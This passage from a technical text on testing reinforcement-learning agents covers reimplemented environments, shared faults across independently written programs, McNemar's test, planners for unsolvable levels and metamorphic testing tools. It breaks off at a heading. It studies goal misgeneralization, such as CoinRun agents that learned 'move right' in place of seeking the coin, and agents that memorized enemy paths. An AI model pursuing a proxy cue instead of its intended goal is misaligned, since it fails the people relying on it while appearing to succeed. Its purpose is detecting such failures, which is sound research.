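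Tosch and colleagues first had to show that their rewrites were close to the original games. A perfect rewrite would produce the same images as the original when given the same sequence of button presses. They could not achieve this because they had neither the source code nor a reliable description of the games. The manual for Breakout, for example, mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist.

They compared trained agents instead. For each game, they ran three learning algorithms ten times each, training every agent for 50 million steps and then having it play 30 games. They counted a rewrite as similar to the original if agents scored comparably on both and ranked in roughly the same order, but they give no numerical threshold for either criterion. In Space Invaders they could compare only the rankings, because Toybox has just the first level and the scores are on different scales.

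This is fairly weak evidence that the games are the same. The team had tuned the rewrites to make the agents' performance comparable, so some agreement was inevitable. Similar scores after separate training also don't show that an agent trained on the original could play the rewrite.

The experiment on Amidar is more informative about what agents learn. Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player moves through a maze and has to stay clear of enemies. From watching the original, Tosch and colleagues concluded that the enemies go round in fixed loops, probably stored in a lookup table. They built Toybox's enemies the same way and trained agents against them. Then they replaced the table with three other rules:

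- enemies travel diagonally and turn back at the edges of the board, which is how a common description of the game has them move
- enemies choose a random direction at every junction
- enemies wander until the player is in their line of sight, then give chase.

The agent at first seemed to handle the new rules, because enemies start far from the player and it could score for a while whatever they did. Tosch and colleagues then started the enemies close to the player and were surprised that the agent still did well. It was using up its jumps, which carry the player past enemies, at the start of the game. When the researchers also disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under all three new rules but not with the lookup table. They conclude that agents may have memorized the paths they had seen rather than learned to avoid enemies.

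The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changed more than the enemies' paths. As the researchers explain, moving an enemy that follows a table has no effect, because it jumps to the next position listed. These enemies therefore can't have crowded the player as the others did, and crowding alone could explain some of the quick deaths. Enemies that chase the player are also more dangerous. A second table, with different loops of the same length and speed, would have changed the paths without bringing the enemies closer or making them chase the player.

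The loops that enemies follow in Amidar are a good example of one author's habit. The game's concept doesn't require them, and a programmer working from the common description would have written diagonal movement instead. An agent that had memorized the loops would then have faced unfamiliar enemy movement in the reimplementation, even if nobody had suspected the loops beforehand. Tosch and colleagues wanted a faithful copy, so they reproduced the loops and had to think of the test themselves.

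### Why a faithful port keeps the cue

Programmers often port an environment, which means rewriting it in another language, to make training faster. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had coding agents produce fast versions of five environments, including Pong, a Pokémon battle simulator and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They checked each one in four stages:

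1. Test each component separately.
2. Test the components together.
3. Run 100 whole episodes in both versions with the same seeds and the same actions, and compare every observation and reward.
4. Train agents in each version and run them in both.

The early stages matter because a mismatch between whole episodes doesn't show where the fault is. With only whole-episode comparisons, the coding agent still hadn't produced a correct HalfCheetah after 42 rounds of repair. One of its bugs was a force with the wrong sign, which a test of the physics components caught immediately. With all the stages in place, the port took five rounds.

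In the last stage, the researchers accept two versions as equivalent if a statistical test places the difference in average score within a margin chosen for that environment. They report that all five environments pass, but the printed scores for HalfCheetah don't support this. Agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version, a difference of 107, which exceeds the margin of 100. They also note that a stronger agent may reach situations that weaker ones never reach, where further differences could appear.

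Even a perfect result in these checks would not reveal cues. A perfect port generates the same level as the original for every seed, so if the original always puts the coin on the right, the port does too, and an agent that runs right will do equally well in both. To find a cue, a tester needs a second program that sets the same task but differs from the first in as many other ways as possible.

Unnoticed changes can also occur when the experimenter believes the environment is fixed. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a differential test on five published implementations of the training algorithm PPO. They gave all five the same training settings and ran each five times on each of the same 56 Atari games. Three implementations produced agents that beat a professional human tester in half of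 their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15 percent.

The three good implementations still differed significantly from one another in nine games. Part of the cause was the environment's limit on episode length. Two implementations capped episodes at 108,000 frames, while the third used a different environment library with a higher default limit. In Atlantis, agents from the third averaged about 2.1 million points, against 0.9 million for each of the others. With the limit set to 108,000 frames, their average dropped to 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared in three of the nine games. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

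### Generated worlds for language-model agents

Language-model agents also train in generated worlds, such as a made-up shop with software tools or a collection of articles to search. The generator may include sentence templates, rules for posing questions and sometimes another language model that writes the content. Changing any of these makes a new version of the generator, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

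*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to generate all its data. A program invents people with family ties, friends, jobs and hobbies, and fills in a template to write an article about each person. It then poses questions such as "Who is the friend of Alice's parent?", which chain together up to seven links. The agent must search the articles for the answer, and its reward depends only on the final answer. Kabra and colleagues trained four small language models on about 55,000 such questions.

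In a new-seeds comparison, the trained models did as well on a new fictional population of the same size as on the one they had trained on. They did slightly worse on a population ten times as large, where there are more articles to confuse. The models had therefore not just memorized the invented facts. But both new populations used the same article templates and question rules as the training population, so these tests can't show whether the models depended on those templates or rules.

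Questions that other people had written about real articles are a better test of that. Every model did better on all six such benchmarks after training in the fictional worlds. Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA, for example, rose from 44.2 to 64.1 out of 100. The models had learned something that doesn't depend on the templates, though they may also have picked up some habits that do, which the average gain wouldn't reveal.

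Kabra and colleagues also changed the rules for questions while keeping the articles fixed. One new version added conditions to the chains, as in "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice". The conditions accidentally gave the models a shortcut, though they should have made the questions harder. Because some attributes are rare, a model could paste the whole question into the search tool and get the right articles back at once. Models trained on this version stopped breaking questions into steps, which hurt their performance on real questions.

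Two of the benchmarks contain the same network of facts and the same questions, one with real names and the other with invented ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher with the real names, presumably because it remembered some of the facts. Training on questions about real Wikipedia articles widened the gap to 11 points, and training in the fictional worlds closed it. Because only the names differ, comparing these two benchmarks isolates dependence on remembered facts much better than comparing two unrelated ones could.

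When a language model writes the environments, the generator's version number should include the model's name. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write tools and instructions. Automatic checks then discard about 89 percent of the proposed tools, so the checks also shape the environments, and loosening them would be another version change. *AutoEnv* (2025) uses Claude-4-Sonnet to write whole environments, each with its own level generator. In its learning experiments, the same model also works out how to improve the agents. Any habits Claude-4-Sonnet has in designing games may therefore also affect how it tunes agents to play them. Testing the agents in environments written by a different model would check for this directly.

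In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built chains of environment versions, each a controlled edit of the one before. Starting from an online shop with 51 software tools, they made 50 chains of four versions. The first edit adds a capability, such as payment by instalments. The next adds shortcuts, such as a tool that looks up a customer's purchases directly. The last removes or disables some tools. The table gives the share of task steps that five language models completed.

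| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues compare each column with the original shop. Because the edits accumulate, comparing neighbouring columns isolates a single edit better. By that comparison, all five models did worse after the removals. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task in the last version, up from 8.1 in the original, as it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

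These figures are not evidence of a learned cue, since the researchers had not trained the models on the original shop. The tasks are also new in each version, so some of the change may come from the tasks and not the edit. In an experiment closer to a test of dependence, the models received a record of their work in an earlier version. Most then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and some completed less, probably because the record described tools and routes that had since changed.

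### When different authors share the same habit

A reimplementation helps only if its author makes some different choices. Programmers who work separately may still make the same choices, and the classic evidence for this comes from safety engineering.

Engineers sometimes run several versions of a critical program and let them vote on each output. The case for this depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

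Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

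Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later used a formal model of such failures and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared faults.

The result also holds for programs that AI writes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of inputs and the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

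1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ).

The middle term is the chance that none fails, and the last is the chance that exactly one does. For a million inputs, the formula predicted about 115 joint failures, but Ron and colleagues counted 429. Programs by different agents and in different languages shared faults, and many of these faults traced back to especially hard or ambiguous passages of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) extends the question to twelve language models and 224 programming problems.

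Separately written level generators are probably more likely to share faults than separately written versions of the anti-missile program. A fault in the anti-missile program breaks the specification, so a careful programmer has a reason to avoid it. Putting the coin at the right-hand end breaks nothing, because the task description doesn't specify where the coin goes. Each author has to choose, and platform games conventionally run from left to right. Other common choices, such as placing the goal far from the start, also have good reasons behind them, and different authors will tend to think of the same ones.

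Programmers who work independently are unlikely to all share an unusual habit, but they can still all share a popular one. Suppose 80 percent of programmers would put the coin on the right. If a tester commissions three reimplementations from programmers who have never met, the chance that all three put it there is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

Versions by the same team are likely to share even more design choices. Cobbe and colleagues' two releases of CoinRun differ in what the image shows, but both put the coin at the right-hand end. Moving an agent from one release to the other might therefore not have revealed that it ran right and ignored the coin. If its score had dropped, the cause would probably have been the squares that show velocity, which one release lacks, and not the coin.

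Multiple implementations help even when they are not fully independent. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and combined each group's outputs by voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Similarly, a second generator may expose a quirk of the first even if the two share several others. But if an agent does equally well on both, both authors may have made the same choice. The tester can check where each program puts the goal, for example, but needs some idea of what to look for.

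## Deciding whether a difference is a fault, and whose

Suppose a tester changes 200 levels, and an agent that solved 190 of the originals solves only 150 of the changed versions. The agent may have been following a cue that the change removed, but it is best to rule out four other possible explanations first.

| Explanation | Check | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | count the pairs lost and the pairs gained | nothing |
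| Unsolvable level | search for a solution without using the agent | the change, or the generator |
| Unfamiliarity | make an equally strange change that leaves the cue in place | the range of training levels, if such levels matter |
| Lost skill | record how the agent fails | training in that skill |
| Followed cue | find a level where the cue predicts a particular wrong action | the regularity in the training levels |

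### Chance

An agent's result in a level can vary from run to run, and 200 levels are only a sample of what the generator can produce. The tester should therefore compare each level with its own changed version:

| | Solves the changed level | Fails the changed level |
|---|---|---|
| **Solves the original** | 145 | 45 |
| **Fails the original** | 5 | 5 |

In 150 pairs the agent had the same result both times. If the change made no difference on average, each of the other 50 pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so they would split roughly 25 to 25. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even. With b losses and c gains, its statistic is

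(b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 5)² / 50 = 32.

Chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests, and up to 32 about once in 65 million.

Treating the two success rates as separate samples would give 31.4 here, almost the same result. Pairing matters more when some levels are much harder than others. Suppose the agent solves 110 originals and 90 changed versions, with 22 pairs lost and 2 gained. Treating the success rates as separate samples gives 4.0, barely over the threshold, but McNemar's statistic is 16.7. The agent fails 88 of the levels in both versions, and pairing removes the variation caused by these differences in difficulty between levels.

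The formula is an approximation, and the choice of test version matters when few pairs change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with 7 changes in one direction and 1 in the other. The formula gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact version, which counts the possible splits, gives 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸ = 0.070, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They recommend the mid-p version, which gives the observed split half its weight, for a p-value of 2 × (1 + 4)/2⁸ = 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios, the mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5 percent. The exact version's rate averaged only 2 percent, so it misses real differences unnecessarily often.

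McNemar's test detects only a net change. A transformation that causes 45 losses and 45 gains scores zero, although it may have affected 90 levels. To check, the tester can run the original levels twice and count how many results differ without the transformation. If the agent has a 95 percent chance of solving each level, about 19 of 200 results will differ, so 90 would be far too many to attribute to chance. If neither the game nor the agent involves randomness, a single loss is a real violation, and the statistics only help to estimate how common losses are.

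These calculations also concern only one trained agent. The experiments with 100 maze agents showed that agents differing only in their training seed can prefer different objects. Testing a claim about a training method therefore requires several agents, however many levels the tester uses.

### Twenty transformations, or no violations at all

A tester who tries 20 harmless transformations, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. McNemar's statistic must then exceed about 9.1 instead of 3.84. With 50 changed pairs, a split of 32 to 18 would pass the ordinary threshold, but the corrected one needs at least 36 to 14, which the split of 45 to 5 easily exceeds.

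Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes detects more. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With either method, the count has to include every transformation the tester tried, not just the ones that gave interesting results.

If a transformation causes no violations in 300 pairs, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. For n pairs with no violations, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 20 transformations cause no violations in 300 pairs each, and the tester wants 95 percent confidence in all 20 limits together, each limit rises to about 2 percent.

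The rule is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no harmful events does not show that a treatment causes none, and advises asking how thorough the search for them was. For agents, the 300 levels have to be a random sample from the generator, and only pairs that could have violated the relation count. If the relation is that success should carry over, a level the agent originally failed can't violate it, so the first example has 190 usable pairs instead of 200. The limit also doesn't cover lucky successes, because they cause no violation.

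### Unsolvable levels

Moving a coin or a wall can leave a level without a solution, and the agent is not at fault for failing it. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, check for this with a tool called AIProbe, which runs a planner beside the agent. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. The tool works in four steps:

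1. It reads a file that lists what can vary in the environment, such as the size of a grid and the number of lava tiles. It divides each range into equal intervals and samples from all of them, so that the samples cover the whole range.
2. It picks starting and goal states in the same way, which gives a set of tasks.
3. The planner tries out actions in the simulator until it finds a safe way to the goal. It doesn't use the agent's policy or reward.
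4. If the planner solves a task and the agent doesn't, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner finds no solution, it reports an environment error.

Mehta and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 tasks in each of several domains. They tested ordinary agents and deliberately handicapped ones, for example by hiding part of the state. The table gives averages over ten sets.

| Domain | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Errors, ordinary agent | Errors, part of the state hidden |
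|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (avoiding another aircraft) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Lava (crossing a grid) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

The ordinary Lava agent failed 68 percent of its tasks, and every task it failed was unsolvable. This is unsurprising because the agent plans its route with a correct model of the grid, but it shows how misleading a raw failure rate can be. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to reach three landmarks without colliding. Hiding the agents' positions from one another caused thousands of failures, nearly all in solvable tasks.

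In ACAS Xu, the handicapped agents made fewer errors than the ordinary one. Mehta and colleagues found that these agents flew faster and so avoided collisions. However, the paper's counts for this domain are hard to compare because its tables give from 54 to 483 failures for the ordinary agents.

The planner often can't determine what caused a failure. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the agent failed about 7,900 tasks, and AIProbe couldn't attribute any of them. Its search relies on the same actions always having the same effect, which the robot's physics engine doesn't guarantee.

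An "unsolvable" verdict from AIProbe's search is also not proof that no solution exists, because the search samples action sequences only up to a maximum depth. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, it classed 817 Flappy Bird tasks as unsolvable, whereas a plain breadth-first search could establish this for only 20. Mehta and colleagues describe a breadth-first search as a final check, which makes the gap hard to explain. In Lava the two methods' totals matched, with 6,938 unsolvable tasks and no timeouts.

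Even when the planner finds a solution, the agent may not have had a fair chance. The planner can try a route in the simulator, back up and try another, while the agent has to act on what it observes. In CoinRun, a planner could find a coin far outside the agent's field of view. Mehta and colleagues count missing observations as agent errors, but the designer decided what the agent could observe.

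In the example of 200 pairs, suppose a planner shows that 12 of the 45 lost levels became unsolvable. The tester should discard every pair whose changed level has no solution. That leaves 33 losses and at most 5 gains. With 5 gains, McNemar's statistic is 28²/38 = 20.6, so the drop is still too large to attribute to chance. The unsolvable levels also show that the transformation needs repair.

### Unfamiliar levels

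A solvable level may still contain something the agent has never encountered. Moving the coin away from the end wall in CoinRun shows the agent two new things, a coin partway along the level and an end wall with no coin. Comparisons with human players can show that a level is manageable, but people don't share the agent's narrow experience.

A better check is a control transformation that looks just as strange but leaves the cue intact. The tester could, for instance, leave the coin at the right-hand end and put a harmless object of the same size where the moved coin would have gone. Suppose the agent loses 8 of its 190 successes with this control and 33 when the coin is moved. The strange object then accounts for perhaps a quarter of the losses. The match is never perfect, since the control doesn't reproduce the bare end wall. Using several controls that each introduce one new sight therefore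 helps.

The tester can also train an agent on levels that have the harmless objects in the middle but still have the coin at the end, so that the agent gets used to seeing objects there. If this agent runs past a moved coin, it is probably not because an object in the middle of the level is unfamiliar. But this is a new agent, so the result is evidence about the training setup and not directly about the agent that failed.

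### Lost skill

An agent that dies on its way to the coin gets the same final score as one that ignores the coin, so the tester has to record how each episode ends.

Langosco and colleagues separated two kinds of failure in CoinRun. They counted a failure of capability when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and a misgeneralized goal when it missed the coin but reached the end. Reaching the end clearly shows that the agent kept most of its skills.

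They measured capability failures on the training levels, though, where the coin was usually in its normal place, and missed coins on levels where it was placed randomly. The two rates therefore don't show whether moving the coin made the agents die more often. A paired test would, because it records what happens on the same level before and after the move. If 28 of the 33 losses end at the right-hand wall and 5 end in lava, lost skill can explain only a few of them.

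The successes need checking too, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring how many coins an agent would collect if they were invisible. In the running example, the agent solved 75 percent of the changed levels. If it would have collected an invisible coin in 70 percent of them, its score is very weak evidence that it was looking for the coin.

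The baseline can also reveal a weak influence, such as these agents' slight attraction to the coin, that a tester would miss by looking only at the most striking failures.

### Telling one cue from another

Even after ruling out the other explanations, the tester may not know which cue the agent follows. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin lay to the right and next to a wall, so "go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "move right" all led to the same place. Moving the coin separates "go to the coin" from the other two, but an agent that ends up against the wall could be following either "go to the wall" or "move right".

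Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it.

| What the agent follows | Coin moved, solid wall | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| the wall | goes to the wall | stops at the wall, or comes back to it |
| the direction | goes to the wall | keeps going right |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time. If these were independent trials, the true rate of stopping there is probably below 2.6 percent, by the rule of three. The result is strong evidence for "move right" over "go to the wall", but the researchers acknowledge that other objectives might also fit the behaviour in their experiments.

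With the permeable wall, the agent did what the "move right" hypothesis predicted. The wall was as unfamiliar to the agent as a moved coin, but unfamiliarity explains this result poorly, because a confused agent might have stopped, turned round or wandered. A test is much more informative when each hypothesis predicts a particular action than when they all predict only a lower score.

The training algorithm, PPO, trains one part of the network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

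The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they caution that these maps alone don't rule out the coin having some influence.

The critic is not a reliable guide to what the actor will do, so the tester still has to test the behaviour. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, which on its own would suggest that reaching the wall was the agent's goal, but the actor then continued through it. The actor and critic had learned to rely on different things, although they share most of their network.

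Langosco and colleagues' agent-against-device test is a more formal check for lost skill. It compares how well a goal and a simple rule explain a path. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the researchers' artificial grid paths to the goal's old position have a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7 percent for the partly random paths. Paths to the correct goal also scored 99.99 percent, so a high probability doesn't mean the agent has the right goal.

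The verdict depends on which goals and rules the tester includes. In the grid experiment, every possible goal was a square to reach. "Keep moving right" is not a square, so it was not a possible goal, but it could easily count as one of the simple rules. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing and weighting a sensible set of goals is generally hard. For CoinRun, the permeable wall is a much more practical test.

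### Can fitted thresholds hide an old fault?

Many relations need a threshold, because two runs will rarely match exactly. Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *MDPMORPH* (2025), present a framework that learns the thresholds from the agent. It has nine relations:

- Three state that a slight change to the starting state should barely change the agent's first action.
- Three state that such a change should barely affect the last states of the episode.
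- One states that playing for more steps should earn more reward.
- Two state that identical starts should lead to similar states and similar rewards.

The researchers tested the framework on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker. For each relation, the framework runs the agent on 4,000 test cases. It relaxes the threshold whenever the agent violates the relation and tightens it slightly otherwise. It stops when the threshold settles and the agent causes no violations.

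To measure how well the relations detect faults, Li and colleagues damaged copies of each trained network, for example by shuffling weights or disabling a layer. On average, a relation detected 84 percent of the damaged agents (73 percent in Cart Pole, 93 percent in Lunar Lander and 87 percent in BipedalWalker). Every damaged agent was detected by at least one relation. The most effective relation compared rewards from identical starts and detected about 96 percent.

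Most of these faults were severe. The original agents completed between 90 and 96 percent of their tasks, while the damaged ones averaged 7 percent in Cart Pole, 42 percent in Lunar Lander and 21 percent in BipedalWalker. Only 9 of the 240 damaged agents did at least as well as the original, so counting successes alone would have exposed nearly all the others. But an agent that follows a cue has an intact network and scores well on ordinary levels, so the 84 percent is a poor guide to how often these relations would detect a cue.

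Fitted thresholds can also hide a fault that the agent always had. Suppose a test fails a CoinRun agent if it ends its episode too far from the coin, and the tester fits the distance limit to an agent that runs to the right-hand wall. Each time the agent runs past a coin and ends far from it, the fitting procedure counts a false alarm and raises the limit. The final limit will be nearly the length of the level, so the agent will pass the test.

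Li and colleagues state that their procedure assumes the current agent is correct, so the fitted thresholds are suitable only for regression testing, which checks whether later versions have become worse. The original agents failed 4 to 10 percent of their tasks but caused no violations in any test. Some of those failures may not have broken any of the nine relations, but the fitting would have relaxed the thresholds to allow any that did.

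Fitting helps account for chance. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues), a companion paper on the tool, describes a damaged Cart Pole agent that balanced the pole in one run. In a second run from the same start, it pushed the cart the wrong way and the pole fell. The environment includes random noise, and the tool runs each pair only once by default, so this pair alone doesn't show that the fault is serious. The original agent's behaviour under the same noise is a useful comparison.

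A fitted threshold reflects both the normal effects of noise and any faults the agent already had. To find those faults, the tester needs a threshold from another source, such as the task's requirements or a policy they know to be good. The tool also lets the user set thresholds by hand.

### Gimitest

The tests in this section need code that changes an environment, runs the agent and records what happened. Gimitest, an open-source Python tool by Gross and colleagues, does this. It works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two widely used libraries of training environments, and with other libraries with a similar interface.

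Such environments have a `reset` function, which starts an episode, and a `step` function, which carries out one action. Gimitest wraps both, so the tester can add code that runs before or after either one. For example, the tester can move an object just after `reset` and check the relation during the episode. A logger can save the states, actions and rewards from every step. The tester needs these to sort failures by how they ended.

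Gross and colleagues applied the relaxation method to Cart Pole, where a pole that starts closer to upright should be easier to balance. They found more than 100 cases in which the agent balanced the pole from the harder start but not from the easier one. The starting angles and positions in these cases were typically high or negative. A tester should check that training included such starts before calling these cases faults of the agent.

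They also searched for starting pushes that make a Lunar Lander agent fail. Two of the search methods concentrated on particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that pushes down and to the right were especially dangerous. A targeted search is good for finding failures but makes them look more common than they are, so the rule of three and the other estimates of violation rates need randomly chosen levels.

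Gimitest doesn't determine what counts as a fault, so the tester still has to supply the relations, the controls and any planner. Its developers also haven't studied environments that depend on outside simulators, such as the driving simulator Carla. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, which can be a real limitation because running one agent on 300 levels and 20 changed versions of each takes 6,300 episodes, even if each original runs only once.

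## Which transformations can be specified without knowing the cue

Gimitest and similar tools leave the choice of transformation to the tester. The choice is easy if the tester already suspects a cue. Someone who thinks an agent runs to the right-hand wall can move the coin and watch what happens. But the tests are much more valuable if they can also expose cues that nobody has thought of, and there is a simple argument that they can:

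1. The specification of the task names what should matter to the agent.
2. Everything else that the generator sets is incidental.
3. A designer can vary the incidental parts, or move the goal while keeping them fixed, without guessing which of them predicts the goal.
4. A designer can therefore break the link between a cue and the goal without knowing the cue.

The argument is mostly right, but each of its premises needs some repair.

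### Objections to the premises

Specifications are rarely complete. "Reach the yellow line" doesn't settle whether colour or shape should count when an object has only one of the two, and the designer may never have thought about it. The designer can fill this gap by deciding what they want, but that decision doesn't determine which cue an agent follows. Writing down the transformations helps, because a designer who has to state whether recolouring the line preserves the task will notice that the specification doesn't cover this case.

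Details outside the specification can also matter. "Collect the coin" doesn't mention lava, but an agent that ignores lava dies. People misjudge which changes matter even for computer programs, where "does the same thing" has an exact meaning. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes research on tools that detect software defects. That research found that many publicly shared transformations intended to preserve a program's behaviour actually changed it.

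False alarms are common. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 967 violations by hand, and on average 62 percent were real faults. Some of the rest came from tasks with several right answers rather than from the transformations. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that gives one answer before the change and the other after it has made no mistake.

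Instead of calling a change "incidental," a tester should state which of the three senses of "the same task" defined earlier it preserves. For example, a tester can move the lava as long as the level stays solvable, but should then expect only success to carry over. If the tester claims that a change preserves more than it does, the checks for unsolvable levels and lost skill will catch many of the resulting false alarms. Ruling out a valid change is worse, because no check catches that mistake. A designer who assumes that a platform game must have its coin at the end of the level will never move it.

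Designers can still vary only what they think of. Redrawing all the generator's random numbers doesn't fully solve this problem. In CoinRun, it would never move the coin, because the coin's place at the right-hand end isn't random. It is safer to list what the finished level contains. Every object has a position, an appearance and a number of copies, and the tester can change each of these whether or not the generator draws it at random. The list may be long, but making it requires little imagination.

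Of the transformations on the list, moving the goal is far more powerful than changing the sky, which tests only whether the agent depends on the sky. A cue is something linked to the goal, so moving the goal breaks the link to every cue that doesn't move with it.

### Redrawing the goal

One transformation removes the goal from a finished level, leaving the layout L, which includes the walls, the start, the obstacles and the decorations. It then places the goal in one of the n cells the agent can reach from the start, chosen uniformly at random, and changes nothing else.

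Now let f be any rule that picks a cell from the layout alone. It could be "the farthest dead end", "the cell beside the tallest wall" or something that no person would ever think of. For a given layout, f(L) is one particular cell. If G is the cell with the goal, then

P(f(L) = G | L) ≤ 1/n.

The two sides are equal if f picks a reachable cell, and the left side is zero if it doesn't. A rule that also uses chance can't do better, because its success rate is an average of numbers that are each at most 1/n. The result covers every f, so the tester doesn't have to list them. It does depend on the uniform draw, because with any other distribution some cell would hold the goal more than 1/n of the time, and a rule could favour that cell.

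The toy maze has eight dead ends, and the agent has time to visit one. Suppose three programmers write generators that place the goal by different rules, and an agent trained on each generator learns its rule perfectly. The tester knows none of the rules and runs the same test on all three agents and on a fourth agent that walks to the goal itself.

| What the agent follows | Score on its own generator | Score with the goal redrawn |
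|---|---|---|
| the farthest dead end | 100% | 12.5% |
| the dead end nearest the top right corner | 100% | 12.5% |
| the dead end with the most turns on the way | 100% | 12.5% |
| the goal | 100% | 100% |

An agent can also go to the goal in a share p of mazes and follow the layout in the others, in which case it scores p + (1 − p)/8. A score of 50 percent would mean that p is about 43 percent.

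With only eight dead ends, the tester can place the goal in each one in turn instead of choosing at random. An agent that always picks the same dead end in a given layout will then succeed exactly once per maze. Over 25 mazes it succeeds in 25 of 200 episodes, with no sampling error from the goal's position. Each success also shows which dead end the agent chose in that maze, so after the test the tester can look for the cue in what those 25 dead ends have in common.

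Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran an exhaustive test of this kind on their 13-by-13 corner maze. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 positions and coloured a map of the maze by the agent's average return. Agents trained with more advanced methods, or with more exceptions to the corner rule, succeeded with the cheese in more positions. Some agents still had blind spots, where they failed for no obvious reason, and an average across all positions would have hidden these. The researchers excluded only cells occupied by a wall or the mouse, so a cell with no route to it would also look like a failure.

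In an open maze the baseline is higher than 1/n, because an agent picks up any goal that lies on its way. A mouse that passes through k different cells without looking for the cheese will find it k/n of the time. If its route to the corner covers 20 of 122 cells, it will find the cheese 16 percent of the time. The baseline can be much higher in other games, as the crude CoinRun script showed. The invisible-coin check described earlier can be used to estimate it.

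An agent with enough time could find the goal by searching the whole maze, without using any information about the goal's position. Its success rate would be 100 percent, but this would not show whether it used that information. The tester should instead look at which dead end the agent enters first, or compare the length of its route with the shortest one. The agent must also be able to see the goal. In CoinRun, the coin is often out of view, so even a perfect coin-seeker may set off in the wrong direction.

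Moving the goal within a fixed layout works better than editing the generator to build a new level around each new goal. A generator that carves a corridor to the goal, or puts a wall behind it, would create new clues to the new position. If the layout stays fixed, any traces of the old position now point to the wrong place, as the test requires. The result applies only to cues in the layout, so it doesn't cover a marker that moves with the goal or a habit such as collecting every key.

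### Breakout with one brick left

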